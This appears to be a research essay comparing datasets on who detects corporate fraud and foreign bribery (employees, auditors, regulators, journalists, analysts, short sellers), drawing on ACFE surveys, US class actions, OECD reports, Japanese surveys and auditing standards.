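Of the examiners who responded, 59 percent work in-house for a single organization, 22 percent for firms that organizations hire, and 17 percent for law enforcement agencies. When a cashier tells the shop manager that a colleague is stealing, and the manager dismisses the colleague the same day, no examiner gets involved, so the survey probably misses many of the simplest tips.

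The rule that examiners must have identified the perpetrator may have the opposite effect. A tip often names a suspect, while a reconciliation may reveal only that money is missing. If cases without a known culprit more often begin with the discovery of missing money, leaving them out raises the share of cases attributed to tips. The published data don't show which effect is larger.

The survey may also overstate how much fraud internal auditors find and understate how much external auditors find, because respondents describe cases from their own work. Internal auditors make up 22 percent of respondents and external auditors only 2 percent. Respondents' jobs matter less for tips, which can reach an examiner in any job.

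Each examiner reports only his or her largest case, so the median loss of $104,000 is probably higher than the median for all the frauds they investigated. Counting one case per examiner also gives less weight to the cases of busy examiners. About 29 percent of respondents had investigated more than 20 frauds in the past two years, while 41 percent had investigated five or fewer.

The number of cases in an industry also doesn't measure how common fraud is there. Banking and financial services supplied 439 cases in 2026, more than any other industry, but ACFE cautioned in 2022 that the industries with the most cases might simply employ the most certified examiners.

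ACFE's often-quoted estimate that organizations lose 5 percent of their revenue to fraud is the examiners' opinion, not a total of known cases. Such opinions are uncertain. In a separate survey, ACFE and Anti-Fraud Collaboration's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies* (2025), people who worked at or with these companies gave a median estimate of 2.5 percent for all fraud, detected or not. Known losses at the companies whose employees and directors supplied figures came to just over 1 percent of revenue. Although this survey covered a narrower group of companies, it counted more types of fraud, including cyberattacks and cheating by customers, so its estimate could have been higher than 5 percent.

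### Why employees' share is lower in the class actions

The ACFE survey's 43 percent and the class actions' 17 percent measure different things, so the table compares employees and external auditors on the same basis in both sets of cases. The second column excludes frauds in the ACFE survey that were found through internal audit, management review, document examination, account reconciliation or monitoring.

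| Detector and sample | Share of all cases (%) | Share without frauds the company found itself (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, ACFE survey | 24 | 41 |
| Employees, class actions | 12 | 17 |
| External auditors, ACFE survey | 2 | 4 |
| External auditors, class actions | 7 | 11 |

On either basis, employees' share is at least twice as large in the ACFE survey, and external auditors' share is much smaller. The kind of fraud could explain the difference. External auditors check financial statements, which were falsified in 6 percent of the ACFE cases, and most of those cases also involved theft or corruption. The cases without false statements mostly involved stolen money, stolen goods and bribes, which colleagues are well placed to notice.

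In ACFE's 2024 survey, only 5 percent of whistleblowers who didn't use a hotline went first to law enforcement or a regulator. ACFE counts telling a supervisor as a tip if it leads to the discovery of a fraud. Dyck and colleagues could credit an employee only if news reports or other records revealed the employee's role. If an employee quietly told a manager and the company later announced the fraud, they would probably credit the company. They attribute roughly a third of the class-action cases to the company, and some of these may have started with an employee's report.

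The two samples can overlap very little, since the class actions all became public and many of the frauds that examiners investigate never do. In the 2026 survey, ACFE found that somebody alerted the media in 1 percent of cases and that organizations referred 54 percent to law enforcement. Of the organizations that made no referral, 35 percent gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

The ACFE cases closest to corporate fraud are those committed by owners and executives. These made up 16 percent of the frauds and caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees. They also went undetected for a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for ordinary employees' frauds. They may last longer because staff find it harder to report a boss, but a boss can also hide more and override controls that would stop a clerk.

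ACFE also collected more than 100 cases of false financial statements. But the 2026 edition doesn't break down detection methods by type of fraud or by the culprit's rank, so its figures don't show whether employees expose a smaller share of frauds when the people at the top are responsible.

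## What do other records and other countries show?

In other records, figures for how much misconduct employees bring to light range from 2 to 77 percent. The 2 percent is a share of foreign bribery cases that ended in punishment, while the 77 percent is a share of Japanese companies rather than of cases.

No one appears to have repeated the work of Dyck and colleagues on later US cases. The best-known US figures on who uncovers fraud therefore cover frauds that came to light more than twenty years ago, before the Dodd-Frank Act introduced rewards for reporting to the SEC.

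### Why later US cases are hard to code

The SEC's files would be the natural source for newer figures. In a bulletin for investors, the SEC says it gets information about possible violations from market surveillance, investors' complaints, whistleblowers, its other divisions, industry bodies and the media, but it doesn't say what share comes from each.

In *Undisclosed SEC Investigations*, Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues (2019) used some of the SEC's internal data to study whether company insiders trade on what they know about an investigation. The data cover every formal investigation from 2000 to 2017, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. The researchers note that shareholders never learn of most investigations. They also explain that an investigation begins with a lead, such as a whistleblower's tip or a press report, but they did not count who had supplied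 the leads.

Without such data, outsiders can seldom tell what led to a case. The Jim Hamilton Blog (2020), which covers securities law, reported that the defense lawyer Bill Baker told a panel that even the accused company's lawyers don't know at first. A subpoena looks the same to them whether it followed a whistleblower's tip, ordinary market surveillance or an algorithm that picked out a pattern.

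A summary from the University of Colorado (2026) lists corrected accounts and lawsuits as especially strong triggers for an investigation, along with late filings, executive departures and bad news from credit rating agencies. Investigations are also more likely when analysts, journalists or litigators have raised concerns, and less likely when the SEC's regional office is busy.

The event that triggers an investigation can come after someone has already found the fraud. For example, if a bookkeeper tells the board about invented sales, the company corrects its accounts, and the SEC then opens an investigation, the trigger is the correction, even though the bookkeeper found the fraud.

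Even if every SEC case were coded, the results would not simply continue the class-action figures. *The road not taken* compares the two kinds of case and finds that the SEC's accounting cases involve larger and longer misreporting, although the class actions bring larger settlements. A difference between the samples in the share of frauds uncovered by employees could therefore reflect the kind of fraud rather than a change over time.

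### Who reports foreign bribery?

A company that bribes a foreign official to win a contract usually does so for its own benefit, so in that respect foreign bribery is closer to corporate fraud than to theft by staff. It is also hard to find, because neither the company nor the official wants to disclose it and there is rarely an obvious victim to complain.

The fullest record comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that monitors how governments enforce an international treaty against foreign bribery. *The Detection of Foreign Bribery* (2017) covers 263 schemes that ended in sanctions between 1999 and June 2017. OECD staff used court decisions, settlements and information from governments to identify what brought each scheme to light, then asked the governments to check the data. Each scheme counts once, no matter how many people and companies the authorities punished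 for it.

| How the authorities learned of the scheme | Share of schemes (%) |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 55 |
| The company reported itself | 22 |
| Legal assistance between countries | 7 |
| Financial intelligence unit | 2 |
| Investigation into another offense | 2 |
| Referral from an international organization | 2 |
| Law enforcement | 2 |
| Media | 2 |
| Whistleblower | 2 |
| Civil lawsuit, embassy, tax authority, UN oil-for-food program | 1 each |

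(A financial intelligence unit is the agency to which banks report suspicious payments.)

Whistleblowers uncovered 5 schemes, while companies reported 59 themselves. The media uncovered 6, according to the OECD's *The role of media and investigative journalism in combating corruption*, a chapter of the same study.

The cases with unknown sources matter more than any of the small categories. Without them, about 118 schemes remain, of which companies reported half and whistleblowers about 4 percent. At one point, the OECD's *Trust and corporate liability* (2019) mistakenly gives self-reporting's share of all cases, almost a quarter, as its share of cases with known sources.

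In an earlier OECD report, from 2014, whistleblowers also brought to light 2 percent of foreign bribery cases, according to the International Business Times' *OECD Foreign Bribery Report*. But law enforcement uncovered 13 percent and investigative journalism 5 percent, and companies reported themselves in nearly a third of cases. The two reports cover many of the same years, so the differences probably come more from how the OECD classified the cases than from changes in who found the bribery.

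### How an employee's report becomes a self-report

The study credits whoever told the authorities, so it can miss an employee who told the company first, as the class-action study can. For example, if a sales manager alerts the legal department to odd payments to a consultant, and the company's lawyers then go to a prosecutor, the OECD would count this as a self-report by the company.

Bizjet, an American aircraft maintenance company, reported itself through its outside lawyers, who told the US Justice Department that it had bribed employees of government customers in Mexico and Panama. It agreed to pay a penalty of $11.8 million. The OECD's summary lists the lawyers' disclosure as the source of the case but doesn't identify who at Bizjet first noticed the payments.

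The OECD did try to establish how the self-reporting companies had learned of the bribery.

| How the company learned of the bribery | Share of self-reported schemes (%) |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 52 |
| Internal audit | 22 |
| Internal controls or investigation | 7 |
| Checks before a merger or acquisition | 7 |
| Whistleblower | 5 |
| Checks before a stock market listing | 3 |
| Tax authorities | 2 |
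| Disclosure by a third party | 2 |

Five percent of 59 is only three schemes. Adding them to the five that the OECD credits directly to whistleblowers gives eight of 263, or 3 percent. The share would be about 15 percent if all the self-reports of unknown origin had also begun with a whistleblower, and about 70 percent if every scheme whose source is unknown had. Many more self-reports may therefore have begun with an employee, but the study documents only three.

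The count of five may also be too low. The OECD took it from public documents and media reports, and member countries did not validate it as they did the other data. Confidentiality rules in some of these countries forbid linking a whistleblower to a finished case, and authorities rarely discuss whistleblowers in public. The OECD also thinks that weak legal protection keeps many people from going to the authorities.

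The two categories overlap. Most of the five whistleblowers had raised the alarm inside their own organization, much like the hypothetical sales manager. The OECD also doesn't always use "whistleblower" to mean an employee. Its example of successful whistleblowing is an informant who went to the FBI after Vadim Mikerin, an official at a Russian state nuclear fuel company, asked the informant to pay and launder bribes.

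Journalists can lose credit in the same way, because a case that began with a newspaper can be recorded under self-reporting or legal assistance. A company that receives questions from a reporter may investigate and report itself before the story appears. If the story does appear, prosecutors abroad may read it and ask another country for legal help, and that country then learns of the bribery from the request.

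A single country can also differ greatly from the worldwide data. In the United Kingdom, most bribery investigations appear to start with either whistleblowers or companies' self-reports, according to Mondaq's *Part I*, a summary of an OECD review of British enforcement. The summary doesn't separate the two, so it's unclear whether whistleblowers alone account for more than 2 percent of British investigations. But it suggests that the unknown cases in the worldwide data aren't spread evenly among the possible sources.

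### Cases that ended without punishment

All 263 schemes ended in sanctions, which matters because whistleblowers' reports seem to lead to sanctions less often than companies' reports do.

The 2019 chapter adds a sample of 65 closed cases with known sources: 41 from Germany, 8 from Norway, 7 from Finland, 5 from Israel and 4 from Denmark. Some ended in sanctions, while in others the authorities dropped the case or the defendants won.

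| Source | Cases | Cases ending in a sanction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Company's self-report | 9 | 100 |
| Another government agency in the same country | 20 | 65 |
| Media or NGO report | 8 | 25 |
| Whistleblower | Not given | 20 |

The chapter also lists 14 cases that began with information from another country's authorities and 6 that began with information from financial intelligence units. It doesn't give the number of whistleblower cases, but the number must be 5, 10 or 15. Ten of the 65 cases had two sources, so there are 75 sources in all. The listed categories other than whistleblowers account for 57 of these, which leaves at most 18 for whistleblowers. The number must also be a multiple of five, because 20 percent of the whistleblower cases ended in a sanction.

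Whistleblowers were a source in 8, 15 or 23 percent of these cases, compared with about 4 percent of the punished schemes with known sources. Counting only punished cases leaves out four out of five whistleblower cases but none of the self-reports.

The perfect record of self-reports, which the OECD takes as a sign that they are highly reliable, follows partly from how the OECD defines them. A company that reports itself accepts, or indicates that it may accept, that it did wrong, so a sanction is likely from the start. A whistleblower's report may fail because it is mistaken or because the evidence is abroad and the company won't hand it over, and the sanction rates don't distinguish between the two. The sample is also small and mostly German, so the whistleblowers' share could be quite different elsewhere.

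### What Japanese companies report

Since 2022, Japanese law has required businesses with more than 300 employees to have a system for receiving internal reports of wrongdoing. The government's Consumer Affairs Agency surveys businesses about how these systems work.

The Consumer Affairs Agency's *民間事業者の内部通報対応* (2024) covers the latest of these surveys, from December 2023. The agency wrote to all 3,917 listed companies and 6,083 other businesses, and about 3,400 answered anonymously. The agency asked what had led to the discovery of wrongdoing, and companies could choose several answers. The answer "internal reports" included reports to a manager as well as to a hotline.

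In the 2016 survey, the agency had asked which routes were common, according to the Consumer Affairs Agency's *事業者等における通報体制の整備に係る調査結果・参考事案等* (2018).

| Survey and group | Companies naming internal reports (%) | Companies naming internal audit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, with a reporting system | 59 | 38 |
| 2023, with a reporting system | 77 | 52 |
| 2023, without a reporting system | 47 | 16 |

A company where internal reports revealed one case out of ten can tick the same box as a company where they revealed all ten, so the 77 percent is not the share of wrongdoing that employees uncovered.

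A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each case has a 24 percent chance of coming to light through an employee's report, which is the employees' share in the ACFE survey, and that companies tick every route that has ever produced a case. The probability that a company with n cases names internal reports is then

P = 1 − 0.76^n.

P is 75 percent with five cases and 94 percent with ten, so a figure of 77 percent of companies is compatible with 24 percent of cases.

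The survey has a pattern that fits this explanation. Among companies whose hotline received no reports in a year, 57 percent named internal reports as a route to discovery. The share was 80 percent among those with one to five reports and 92 percent or more among those with over five. Companies with busy hotlines are often large and probably have more wrongdoing to find, so more of them will have had at least one case that began with an employee. (The 57 percent also suggests that many employees tell a manager instead of using the hotline.)

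The share of companies naming internal reports rose from 59 percent in 2016 to 77 percent in 2023, and the share naming internal audit rose almost as much. Companies named internal reports 1.6 times as often as internal audit in 2016 and 1.5 times as often in 2023. The Consumer Affairs Agency concludes from the first increase that internal reports have become more important, but companies seem to have selected more answers in general, perhaps because the wording was different.

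Companies without a reporting system named internal reports much less often, but they also tended to be smaller, so the difference doesn't show how much the systems help. Of the businesses with more than 300 employees, 92 percent had a system, compared with 47 percent of the smaller ones. Only about a third of the businesses contacted replied, and the agency warns that those with well-run systems may have been more willing to answer.

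Internal reporting looks less effective in records of Japan's corporate scandals. In *不正早期発見機能としての内部通報制度の課題と提言*, Hayashi and Watanabe of the consulting firm KPMG note that surveys now rank internal reports first among the ways misconduct comes to light. But many of the committees that investigated scandals found that internal reporting had failed to catch the problem early or that employees didn't know about the system. Hayashi and Watanabe also cite a Consumer Affairs Agency survey in which more than 60 percent of respondents had never heard of internal reporting systems or knew only the name. Even at companies with more than 5,000 employees, the figure was over 40 percent.

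The surveys and the committee reports are consistent, because a company can learn of a dozen expense frauds from its staff and still miss the one scandal that reaches the newspapers. The scandals that committees investigate are also cases in which something went badly wrong, so failures of internal reporting will be common among them.

### The datasets side by side

The table adds the class actions and the ACFE survey for comparison. The OECD's figures are for whistleblowers, who are not always employees.

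| Dataset | Type of misconduct | Who supplied the information | Rule for credit | Employees' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US class actions, 1996–2004 | Deception of investors | Researchers, from news reports and other records | One detector per case | 12% of all cases, 17% of those found externally |
| ACFE survey, 2026 | Fraud against the employer | Fraud examiners, on their largest case | One method per case, but a tip can have several sources | 24% of cases |
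| OECD, 1999–2017 | Foreign bribery, punished | Court records and governments | One source per scheme, usually whoever told the authorities | 2% of schemes, or 3% with traced self-reports |
| OECD, five countries | Foreign bribery, punished or not | Governments | One or two sources per case | 8, 15 or 23% of cases |
| Japan, 2016 | Wrongdoing of any kind | Companies with a reporting system | All common routes | 59% of companies |
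| Japan, 2023 | Wrongdoing of any kind | Companies | All routes the company names | 77% of companies with a reporting system, 47% of those without |

The studies' designs explain the most extreme figures fairly well. Japan's percentages are high because they count companies and because an employee gets credit for telling a manager. The OECD's 2 percent is low because an employee who told only the company usually gets no credit, more than half of the sources are unknown, and the larger sample contains only punished cases.

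These records don't show whether employees start bribery cases less often than accounting frauds. The gap between 12 percent in the class actions and 2 percent in the larger OECD sample could be real, since both datasets credit one source per case and attribute many cases to the company itself. Fewer employees may know about a bribe paid through a consultant abroad than about invented sales at headquarters. But the two shares would be equal if just 27 of the roughly 145 bribery schemes with unknown sources had come from whistleblowers.

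The effect of management's involvement is also unclear. The Japanese scandals suggest that internal reporting works less well for the most serious misconduct, but none of these datasets gives the share of cases uncovered by employees separately for frauds by ordinary staff and by top management.

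## What determines how much auditors, regulators and journalists find?

Auditors examine a company's books every year and journalists seldom see them, yet auditors exposed slightly fewer frauds than journalists in the class actions that Dyck and colleagues studied. Access to evidence therefore explains only part of how much each group finds. What people are looking for and what happens to them if they expose a fraud also matter.

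### What an audit can miss

An audit offers reasonable assurance, which *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, 2025) defines as high but not absolute confidence that the financial statements contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is large or serious enough to matter to the people who rely on the accounts. Auditors in more than 130 jurisdictions use the board's standards.

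Under this standard, auditors must plan their work so that they have a good chance of finding material misstatements caused by fraud. They therefore have some duty to search for fraud, contrary to a common view, but they don't have to look for every fraud. Auditors can do their job properly and still miss a clerk's theft of $50,000 from a company with billions in sales.

Auditors also check only some of a company's records. Suppose that a company makes 100,000 entries in its ledger in a year, that 20 of them are false, and that the auditor picks 200 entries at random. The probability that the auditor picks at least one false entry is roughly

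P = 1 − (1 − f)^k,

where f is the fraction of entries tested and k is the number of false ones. Here f is 0.002 and k is 20, so P is only 4 percent.

An auditor who chooses the sample well is much more likely to find fraud. Managers who miss a sales target often invent the missing revenue just before the accounts close. If all 20 false entries are among the 2,000 made in the last few days of the year, and the auditor tests 200 of those, f rises to 0.1 and P to 88 percent. The IAASB requires auditors to test entries from the end of the period and to decide whether they also need to test earlier ones. Auditors must also make some of their checks unpredictable, since managers who know what will be checked can hide false entries elsewhere.

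An auditor who picks a false entry to check must still recognize that it is false. The auditor asks for the contract or invoice behind the entry, and management usually supplies it. If something looks wrong, such as an invoice number out of sequence or a file edited after its supposed completion date, the auditor must investigate. But auditors don't have to run tests designed specifically to find forged documents.

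Collusion can defeat even a careful check. An auditor who doubts a sale can ask the customer to confirm it, but a customer who is part of the scheme will confirm a sale that never happened. If, because of good forgeries and accomplices, the auditor recognizes only three in ten of the false entries in the sample, the chance of finding the fraud in the previous example falls from 88 to 46 percent.

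The IAASB says auditors are more likely to miss frauds by management than frauds by ordinary employees, because managers can alter the records and override the controls that would stop other employees. Accounts also contain many estimates, such as how much customers owe but will never pay. When an estimate proves far too optimistic, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the managers lied or guessed badly.

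### What the new standard changes

The IAASB revised its fraud standard in July 2025, and the new version applies to accounting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026. For companies that use the calendar year, the first audits under it will cover 2027. The IAASB (2025) encourages countries to consider adopting it earlier.

The change that matters most for employees is that auditors must now find out how a company's whistleblower program works, if it has one, and how management deals with the allegations it receives. Auditors must treat any allegation they learn of as suspected fraud and look into it. In one of the standard's examples, an auditor learns of an allegation, made through a hotline, that management inflated earnings through deals with related parties. If the auditor then exposed the fraud, an outside researcher might credit the auditor even though an employee had reported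 it first.

IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), a fact sheet on the revision, describes several other changes:

- Auditors must not favor evidence that supports management's account over evidence that contradicts it.
- They have less room to conclude that a company's revenue carries no risk of fraud.
- Before finishing, they must reconsider whether they assessed the fraud risks correctly and gathered enough evidence.
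- In reports on listed companies, they must put the most important fraud-related matters under a heading that makes clear they concern fraud.

Under the revision, auditors still provide only reasonable assurance and still don't have to test for forgeries. The new rules therefore seem more likely to make auditors follow up other people's suspicions than to help them detect well-made forgeries.

The standard also won't directly affect audits of companies like those in the class actions, because audits of US listed companies follow the rules of a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Cohn reports in *IAASB revises auditor fraud standard* that the American Institute of CPAs' Auditing Standards Board, which sets the rules for other US audits, proposed an update to its own fraud standard a few days before the international revision.

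### What happens to auditors who expose a client

Companies pay the auditors who check them. Dyck and colleagues looked at how often companies changed auditors in the year a fraud came to light, or in the following three months if it came to light late in the year.

| Companies | Observations | Changed auditor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor exposed the fraud | 16 | 50 |
| Another outsider or an employee exposed it | 136 | 15 |
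| Management or the board revealed it | 64 | 14 |
| All large US companies, 1996–2004 | 20,171 | 5 |

(The last row leaves out clients that had to find a new auditor when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed.)

Eight of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client, compared with 15 percent of auditors whose clients' frauds were exposed by somebody else. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first group is wide, from about 25 to 75 percent, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the 16 auditors had faced the same 15 percent risk, eight or more would have lost the client in only about one in a thousand samples.

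It is less clear that speaking up caused auditors to lose these clients. The company ended the relationship in about nine out of ten changes, which fits retaliation. But some auditors may have spoken up because they already expected to lose the client and had little to protect. Many of the auditors' cases also involved corrected accounts, and a company might want a new auditor after a correction.

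An auditor could still benefit from exposing fraud if a reputation for honesty attracted other clients. To test this, Dyck and colleagues studied which of eight auditors, or groups of auditors, companies chose when they switched. In 1999 and 2000, an auditor with 3.6 more frauds among its clients over the previous three years, relative to its market share, was about five percentage points less likely to win a new client. When Arthur Andersen's former clients chose new auditors in 2002, they were slightly more likely to choose auditors that had exposed frauds themselves, but the margin of error was larger than the effect.

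An auditor with a dishonest client had little to gain by exposing the fraud. The auditor's reputation would suffer no matter who exposed it, and speaking up might also mean losing the client. Staying silent was risky mainly when someone else was likely to find the fraud, such as an employee who had seen the same documents.

The way companies hired auditors made this worse. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management appointed the auditors, so auditors who wanted to keep a client had to please the managers whose accounts they were checking. Since then, a committee of independent directors has had to appoint them. Auditors exposed a larger share of frauds after 2002, although other rules changed at the same time.

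### Searching for fraud and running into it

Industry regulators and other agencies exposed twice as many of the class-action frauds as the SEC, although only the SEC has the job of finding financial fraud.

Screening companies for fraud is hard because most companies are honest. Suppose 100 of 5,000 listed companies have fraudulent accounts, and the SEC builds a computer program that flags 80 percent of the frauds but also 5 percent of the honest companies. The program flags 80 fraudulent companies and 245 honest ones, so three quarters of its warnings are false alarms. The staff would have to investigate all 325 to find the 80 frauds, and each investigation can take months.

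A good tip saves most of the work of searching for fraud, since it can name both the company and the false entry. In the early 1990s, an SEC official said that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007).

Industry regulators don't need to do this search, because they are already inspecting the company for another reason. An official who checks an airline's maintenance records, for example, may notice with almost no extra effort that they don't match what the company has told investors.

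The two kinds of regulator are also likely to find different frauds, because the SEC reads financial statements, while a safety inspector sees equipment, products and working conditions. If a drug company invents sales to a customer abroad, a factory inspection probably won't reveal it.

Many industries have no such regulator, and an inspector who finds a safety problem may have it fixed without asking whether the company lied to shareholders. It is also unclear whether exposing a fraud helps a regulator's career. Dyck and colleagues wanted to check but couldn't trace what had happened to the officials.

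### Why journalists expose the biggest frauds

The share of fraud cases that journalists uncover nearly doubles when cases are weighted by fines and settlements, probably because a journalist gains more from a big story. A smaller fraud can take just as long to investigate, but few people want to read about improper accounting at a company they have never heard of. They care more about fraud at AT&T or Halliburton, both on Dyck and colleagues' list of media cases.

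Most of the stories appeared in prestigious publications. *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* published 10 of the 11 from daily newspapers. Magazines exposed five more frauds, and specialist publications such as *Inside Radio* and *Cancer Letter* exposed four.

Dyck and colleagues offer several explanations. Readers may believe an accusation only if it comes from a respected paper, or insiders may take their secrets to the best-known reporters. A large publication also has many advertisers, so it can risk angering one of them. When *Fortune* was about to publish its first critical article on Enron, three executives flew to New York to try to change the editors' minds, and Enron's chairman called the managing editor to complain.

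Dyck and colleagues tested whether exposing a fraud helps a journalist's career by comparing 17 journalists who had done so with 154 others in similar jobs at the same publications. A journalism expert judged whether each person had since moved to a better, equivalent or worse job.

| Change of job | Exposed a fraud, after one year (%) | Colleagues, after one year (%) | Exposed a fraud, after three years (%) | Colleagues, after three years (%) |
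|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 18 | 10 | 24 | 22 |
| Equivalent | 82 | 78 | 71 | 53 |
| Worse | 0 | 12 | 6 | 26 |

Dyck and colleagues conclude that journalists benefit from exposing fraud. Based on the three-year figures, the benefit seems to be mostly protection against a worse job. Four of the 17 journalists had moved up, about as many as expected from their colleagues' record, but only one had moved down, compared with an expected four. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the story from the skill of the reporter, since a reporter good enough to uncover a fraud at Enron would probably have done well without the story.

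### Original reporting and repeated news

A journalist can be the first to publish an accusation of fraud without having discovered the fraud. *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Miller, 2006) separates articles based on reporters' own investigations from those that repeated earlier allegations from analysts, auditors or lawsuits.

He started with 263 accounting frauds that the SEC had acted against between 1987 and 2002, and searched nearly 8,000 publications for earlier reports. In 75 cases, or 29 percent, the press had alleged wrongdoing before the company or the SEC announced anything. But according to CJR, journalists had done substantial original work in only a little over 10 percent of the 263 cases.

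Share prices reflected this distinction, falling by an average of 12.6 percent when an article contained new information and hardly moving when it repeated public allegations. In one of the original investigations, Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the *San Francisco Chronicle*, noticed an advertisement for specialized computer equipment at liquidation prices. He called the number and reached a company that was quietly selling off a line of business while telling the public that it was doing well.

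Greenberg, a columnist, wrote five of the early articles, and no other reporter in the study wrote more than one. Dyck and colleagues also credit him with exposing Ascend Communications. His large share of the record suggests that uncovering fraud through journalism depends heavily on a few people with the time and skill for this work.

Miller's 29 percent includes cases where journalists repeated other people's news, which makes it much higher than the media's share in the class actions. Dyck and colleagues credited the media only if the article didn't attribute its information to somebody else. The two studies roughly agree when only original reporting counts. Journalists exposed 20 of the 216 class-action frauds, or 9 percent, and did original work in just over 10 percent of Miller's cases. The agreement could be partly luck, because the samples cover different years and different kinds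 of case.

Miller also found that the press favors companies with broad appeal and frauds that are cheap to investigate. He found no sign that advertising influenced the coverage of dishonest companies, according to Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof*. This doesn't rule out pressure from advertisers, since the data would not include articles that editors decided not to publish.

Press coverage can also affect which frauds end up in a sample of lawsuits. *The Wall Street Journal* ran a series of articles in 2006 and 2007 on companies that had backdated stock options. According to Tippie College of Business (2021), the newspaper based its investigation on a study by the finance professor Erik Lie. *Does Media Coverage Cause Meritorious Shareholder Litigation?* (2021) finds that, among companies about equally likely to have backdated options, shareholders' lawyers were more likely to sue those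 the newspaper had named.

If lawyers follow the press in other scandals too, class actions will overrepresent frauds that journalists exposed. The effect may be smaller for other frauds, because law firms also react to a falling share price, whatever the cause.

### Analysts and short sellers

Financial analysts can build a reputation by warning investors early about fraud at a company, but they also have reasons to stay quiet. Their bank may want the company's business, and the company may stop talking to them if they issue a warning. An analyst who is wrong alone looks worse than one who makes the same mistake as everybody else.

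The analysts who take the risk of exposing a fraud are mostly successful ones. Dyck and colleagues compared 20 analysts who had exposed a fraud with 397 others who covered the same companies. Half of the 20 were already on *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual list of the best analysts, compared with 10 percent of the others.

Exposing a fraud didn't clearly help analysts rise further. Of the listed analysts who exposed one, 22 percent had lost their place on the list after two years, compared with 50 percent of the other listed analysts. The gap is statistically significant only after adjusting for experience and comparing analysts of the same company, and that test uses only 34 observations.

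Short sellers have a stronger financial incentive, since they profit as soon as other investors believe the bad news. *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) found that short selling in companies that had misstated their accounts rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misstatement, and rose more when the misconduct was more serious. Frauds also came to light faster when there had been more short selling.

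The steady rise suggests that some investors become suspicious long before a fraud is exposed. It doesn't show that short sellers caused the exposure, since they may be drawn to frauds that are easier to spot. But even if they don't cause the exposure, they can limit the damage. Karpoff and Lou found that short selling kept these companies' shares from rising as far above their real value, so investors who bought them overpaid by less.

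The 19 months also suggest a weakness in how Dyck and colleagues identified hidden short sellers. They looked for a jump above the previous year's level, so they could have missed investors who had been betting against the company throughout that year. The adjusted count of cases credited to short sellers could therefore be too low.

### Do auditors and regulators prevent fraud that they don't find?

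Detection shares leave out any frauds that auditors and regulators prevent. Suppose 100 executives would falsify their accounts if nobody checked them, but annual audits deter 60 of them and auditors find 4 of the remaining 40 frauds. The auditors' detection share is 10 percent, although audits prevented most of the fraud. The share would also be 10 percent if audits had deterred nobody and auditors had found 10 of 100 frauds.

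Auditors also stop some misstatements before the company publishes its accounts. An auditor who refuses to approve a doubtful sale may persuade management to remove it, so no fraud comes to light. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe frauds caught this early or measure how much fraud anyone prevents. They make this point mainly about company boards, but it applies to auditors too.

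Some of the best evidence that a watchdog can prevent misconduct without exposing much of it concerns local newspapers. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examines what happened at nearby factories, stores and offices of listed companies after a newspaper closed. Its data cover 26,450 violations that federal agencies penalized between 2000 and 2017, including breaches of safety, environmental and labor rules as well as fraud.

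The researchers compared changes at sites where a newspaper had closed with those over the same period at sites where none had, including other sites of the same companies. In the three years after a closure, the number of violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties rose by 15.2 percent. Violations therefore seem to have become more serious rather than much more common.

Economic decline could both close a town's newspaper and increase violations, so Heese and colleagues tested whether it explained the rise in violations after closures. The rise was concentrated in counties that had only one local newspaper, and among large or well-known companies that reporters would have watched most closely. Violations also rose after closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers but gave factories no obvious reason to break the law.

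The true effect could be larger, because the data include only violations that an agency found and penalized. If a newspaper's reporting had also helped agencies find violations, some of the increase after it closed would be missing from the data. The study is weaker evidence about corporate fraud, since most of the listed types of violation don't involve deceiving investors.

These results support the idea that a watchdog's share of detected fraud can understate its value. They also suggest that official penalties alone may not deter misconduct well, since federal agencies continued to impose them after the newspapers closed, yet misconduct increased. Heese's explanation, quoted by Talking Biz News, is that without press attention a company can pay the penalty and keep its reputation intact.

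Executives may also hold back from fraud because they fear that an employee will report them, and the employees' detection share leaves out frauds prevented this way. The deterrence argument is therefore a reason to be cautious about every group's share, but it doesn't show that auditors or the SEC contribute more than employees.

The work of employees, auditors and regulators can also be hard to separate. To fool an auditor, an executive may need one colleague to forge contracts and another to back up the story, and either of them could later talk. An audit can therefore make an employee more likely to expose a fraud, even if the auditor never notices it. Employees in turn often need a regulator or a court, because reporting a dishonest company has little effect if nobody can punish the company. It would be a mistake, then, to cut audits or the SEC's budget because auditors and the SEC are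 seldom first to expose a fraud. But that record is a good reason not to rely on them to notice a fraud that top managers have carefully hidden.

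## How often is an insider decisive when someone else gets the credit?

Insiders probably help expose many frauds that studies credit to other people, but no study counts how many. Employees exposed 17 percent of the externally detected frauds in the class actions. If every journalist and regulator credited in that study had worked from an employee's hidden tip, the employees' share would be 50 percent. In a separate set of US enforcement cases, more than a fifth involved an employee's complaint, but nearly all of these came after the authorities had begun to investigate.

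### Three meanings of decisive

An insider can be decisive by acting first, by exposing a fraud that would otherwise have stayed hidden, or by changing the outcome, for example by supplying evidence that leads to a heavier penalty. The usual figures for the share of frauds each group detects reflect only who acted first.

Being the first to report a fraud doesn't always achieve anything. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a rival investment firm, told the SEC in May 2000 that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) quotes his complaint that he reported his concerns five times and nobody listened until it was far too late. Madoff's scheme collapsed only in December 2008, when his investors asked for more money than he had. Markopolos was an outsider, but an employee's warning can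 be ignored too.

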